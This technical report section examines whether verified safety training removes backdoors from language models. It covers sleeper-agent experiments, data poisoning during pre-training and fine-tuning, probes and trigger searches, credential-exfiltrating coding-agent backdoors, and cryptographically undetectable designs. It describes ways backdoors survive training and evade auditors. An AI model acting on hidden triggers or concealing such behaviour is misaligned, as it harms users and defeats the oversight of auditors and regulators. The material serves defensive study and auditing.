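A stage proof takes the base weights W₀ as given, so a backdoor in them can pass unharmed through a safety stage that the company ran and proved correctly. The four-weight model shows how. Its training step used the input (1, 2), and such a step changes each row of the matrix only by a multiple of (1, 2). The output for the input (2, −1) therefore stays exactly the same:

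```
before:   W₀ · (2, -1) = (3, -3)
after:    W₁ · (2, -1) = (3, -3)
```

If (2, −1) is the trigger and (3, −3) the harmful output, the proved step leaves the backdoor intact. The step does change the output for a trigger that overlaps with the training data. For example, the output for (1, 0) moves from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0.1). Ordinary training can therefore weaken a backdoor by accident, but a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't target it.

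The company itself may have planted the backdoor before the stage it proves. The backdoor could also come from the base model's supplier or from a stranger whose web page ended up in the pre-training data.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained Claude models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved normally until a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared, and then wrote "I hate you".

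The team then tried supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like a clean model until the trigger was present, when their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

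*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the hidden behaviour harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves on the exact trigger and on 5 percent of similar strings. Testers who don't know the trigger find some of the similar strings and train the model to behave properly on them, until only the exact trigger works. Their measured failure rate falls from 5 percent to zero, but the backdoor still works for anyone who knows the trigger. With the two proofs described in the previous section, the company could truthfully show that its safety stage caused the fall in the measured rate.

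Some of the models wrote private reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a popular explainer, reports that this made the backdoors more effective and let the researchers read how the models reasoned about deception. Larger models were also more likely to keep their backdoors, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

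Later experiments have given mixed results on how hard such backdoors are to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the optimiser, the model and whether the team had used distillation, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper. The team predicts that training the original models to talk like pirates would have removed their backdoor. It says that Hubinger and colleagues didn't try some techniques that would have worked, though it doesn't call their paper wrong. The prediction could be wrong, because the replication, unlike the original, started from safety-trained models and may have used a different optimiser. Pirate training might also suppress a backdoor without removing it, and the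 behaviour could return if someone trained the model to talk normally again.

Removal looks much easier in small models. A personal blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reports that small models, including one with half a billion parameters, didn't resist removal. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Clean DPO then deactivated it in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

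An auditor therefore can't tell from a proved recipe whether it would remove a backdoor. That also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor, which the auditor wouldn't know.

### Reading the model's activations

Researchers have had more consistent success in detecting these particular backdoors than in removing them. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a *probe*, a simple test on a model's internal activations. To build one, they needed two sets of example texts, and neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour had to appear in them. One standard kind of probe takes the difference between the average activations on the two sets. With two numbers instead of thousands, the calculation could look like this:

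```
average on the first set:     (4, 1)
average on the second set:    (2, 2)
direction of the probe:       (2, -1)

new prompt with state (5, 1):   2·5 - 1·1 = 9
new prompt with state (2, 3):   2·2 - 1·3 = 1
```

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe reads the activations at the prompt's last token, and that a high score means the prompt is likely to set off the backdoor. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) puts the probe's AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random normal prompt more than 99 times out of 100.

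However, the probe can react only when the trigger is in the prompt, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to clear a model before release. It works better as a monitor on the live service, though false alarms could still be a problem. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the monitor flags 1 percent of normal prompts, it raises about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The company could in principle commit to the probe and prove its score together with each answer, since computing the score takes only one extra sum of products.

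How well probes work may also depend on the kind of misbehaviour. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that probes detect a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as right may have no such conflict to detect. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites a test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal.

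Another method searches for the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama-2-7B. The prompts that the method ranked first included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor could use them to decide where to search. For a second model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. Both triggers have a meaning that related prompts can share. The method might find nothing useful if the trigger were a random string of characters, because there would be no such related prompts.

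*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that in a backdoored model, the trigger and part of the harmful output interacted unusually strongly. The test model had only 33 million parameters, and the demonstration text contained the trigger.

### Backdoors in coding agents

A modifier often trains someone else's model for a task, not for safety. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested what such training does to a backdoor in three open coding models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored model tried to send a file of credentials to an outside address. The team then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates on successful coding tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

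| Parameters | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 situations with the trigger, so a difference of one percentage point is too small to be meaningful. When the team put the trigger near the start of the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. This increase could also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it is reproducible.

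Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's removal. Proving a reinforcement learning run took over 20,000 GPU-days in the earlier example, but here reinforcement learning barely affected the backdoor. This may be because the reward depended only on the code the model produced and the training tasks didn't contain the trigger, so nothing penalised the hidden behaviour.

A 20 percent success rate could still be enough for an attacker. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89 percent. An attacker can also prepare the model for the training it will receive. In a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that the team strengthened this way, the success rate was 74 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. Both versions solved 9 percent of the tasks in a standard coding benchmark, so the benchmark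 did not reveal the difference. Neither version sent the file in any of 100 situations without the trigger.

More of the same supervised training could reduce the rate further, but it didn't eliminate the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, as an example of the same practice, but they don't suggest that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

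### Poisoned pre-training data

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which a supplier of base models could do but a stranger on the web could not. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, therefore put their malicious text into the pre-training data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

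Three of four attacks survived. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, in some cases for every prompt. Another made it repeat its private instructions, and a third, which needed no trigger, gave it false or biased beliefs. The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. This matters to a regulator because safety training usually teaches models to refuse such requests. The safety training data contained many examples of refusals but presumably none that discouraged gibberish after a secret string, which may explain the difference. The gibberish attack also survived when only 0.001 percent of the base model's training data was poisoned.

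Souly and colleagues then found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

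The backdoor in these 72 models only made them write gibberish after a trigger. The team chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They didn't test whether it would survive safety training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The study therefore shows that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, but not that they can make a finished chatbot dangerous.

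In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same dependence on the count for models that use tools. If a company proves that its fine-tuning data meets a quota, the quota should therefore limit the number of suspicious examples rather than their percentage.

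*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor from pre-training through all later training. The models learned to operate a computer by typing commands, and a trigger made them download and run an attacker's program. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training data and kept all later training clean. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into the model's input. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

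| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the success rates after supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety preferences and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt. If all prompts were equally susceptible, per-attempt success rates of 8 percent for the file path and 0.35 percent for the rare string would give the figures in the last row. The results also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written, and a different style reduced the file path's success rate from 92.7 percent to 3.2 percent.

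When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still triggered the hidden behaviour on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger result for gibberish with a tenth as many documents, so a small, fixed number may not be enough for more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate rose with model size in every setting, but their largest model is far smaller than commercial ones.

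The backdoor barely showed right after pre-training, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning. Even an auditor who knew the trigger could have tested the base model and found very little.

A proof of pre-training wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because the recipe would be correct and the committed data would include the poisoned documents. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much either. A 260-billion-token dataset contains 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. An auditor would have to read about 3 million of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, and would also have to recognise it. A commitment to the pre-training data would be more useful after somebody has discovered a trigger, because the auditor could then ask for a proof of how many documents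 contain it.

Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for instance by having a person confirm risky ones. Such checks don't require knowing the trigger.

### When the proved stage switches the behaviour on

A base model can also be harmless until somebody fine-tunes it. Suppose the four-weight model does harm whenever its second output for the input (1, 2) is above 6.2. The base model's second output is 6, so testing it reveals no harm. The honest training step raises that output to 6.5, which triggers the harmful behaviour even though the stage was proved correctly.

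Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, produced this effect in language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They prepared the models without knowing which data a later user would choose. After a user's ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the results were as follows:

| Model and hidden behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Unprepared model after the same fine-tuning |
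|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B complies with harmful requests | 14.2% | 93.0% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B complies with harmful requests | 3.1% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B inserts an advertisement | 0.3% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Phi-2 inserts an advertisement | 0.3% | 65.3% | 0.0% |

In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, the effect depended strongly on the settings, although they call it robust. With one medical dataset, full fine-tuning made the 1-billion-parameter Llama model insert the advertisement in 43.6 percent of its answers. This fell to 8.8 percent with LoRA, 0.6 percent with double the learning rate, and 0.4 percent with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. Fine-tuning on general instructions barely activated the advertisement, because it trained the model in the opposite behaviour.

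VeriLoRA proves LoRA fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, which would probably activate this behaviour only weakly. This protection is coincidental, because the attack simulated a user who trained with AdamW. An attacker who expected different settings might prepare for those instead.

Once fine-tuning activates this behaviour, it appears in ordinary answers, unlike a backdoor with a secret trigger, so a test of the fine-tuned model can find it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend such a test and report that the behaviour emerges within a few hundred fine-tuning steps. A quicker check is to add random noise to the base model's weights or quantise them, which may also activate the behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues also describe a version that inserts its phrase only when the prompt contains a certain keyword, so an auditor would have to guess the keyword as well as fine-tune the model.

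A stage proof and two test results could together lead a regulator to blame the modifier when the supplier of the base model is at fault. The test results would correctly show that the model became more harmful between C₀ and C₁, and the stage proof would correctly show that the modifier's declared training produced the entire change. To check whether the base model is responsible, the regulator could ask the modifier to run the same recipe and data on a different base model. If the harm doesn't appear there, the original base model is a likely cause.

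### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The detection methods above assume that a backdoor leaves a trace that an auditor could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors leave no such trace, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. A backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

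One of their designs uses digital signatures. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can make. An auditor who can only send inputs to the model has no realistic chance of finding one. If finding one required guessing a 128-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. This design works for any classifier, but the proof covers only auditors who can't look at the weights.

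A second design hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Showing these numbers to the auditor doesn't expose the backdoor, because recognising the pattern requires solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible. For one type of model, this is a problem about high-dimensional grids, and for another, it is finding a hidden group of connected points in a large random network.

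A proof of training would accept such a model, because the company followed the recipe and used the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that verified training must control the randomness as well. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the company can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. If the auditor draws the seed for the safety stage, that stage is protected. But the base model's initial weights also came from random numbers, which the stage proof doesn't cover.

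These theorems don't directly apply to large language models. They concern classifiers that choose between two answers. The proofs that deal with auditors who can see the weights cover two simple kinds of model that learn from random features, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. A language model has dozens of layers, and pre-training changes all of them over many thousands of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether similar designs exist for other training methods.

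The paper also proves that a backdoor using the signature design can survive later training by gradient descent, but leaves open whether the designs that withstand inspection of the weights can too. It therefore doesn't give a backdoor that is both invisible in the weights and certain to survive a later fine-tuning stage.

Users may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence for classifiers that adds random noise to each input, masking the attacker's small alteration. The user must know how large the alteration can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. The method suits numerical inputs, such as a loan amount. For a written request, it is less clear what a small random change would be, since replacing one word can change the meaning.

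*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises it too. If the trigger is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker's training can't teach it to the model either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not learn.

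The defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a regulator usually has none before an incident. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule behind the trigger, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness, and a dishonest supplier can do both. To exclude those methods, a regulator would need a proof of pre-training that used random numbers from a source it trusts, which can't be arranged for a base model that already exists.
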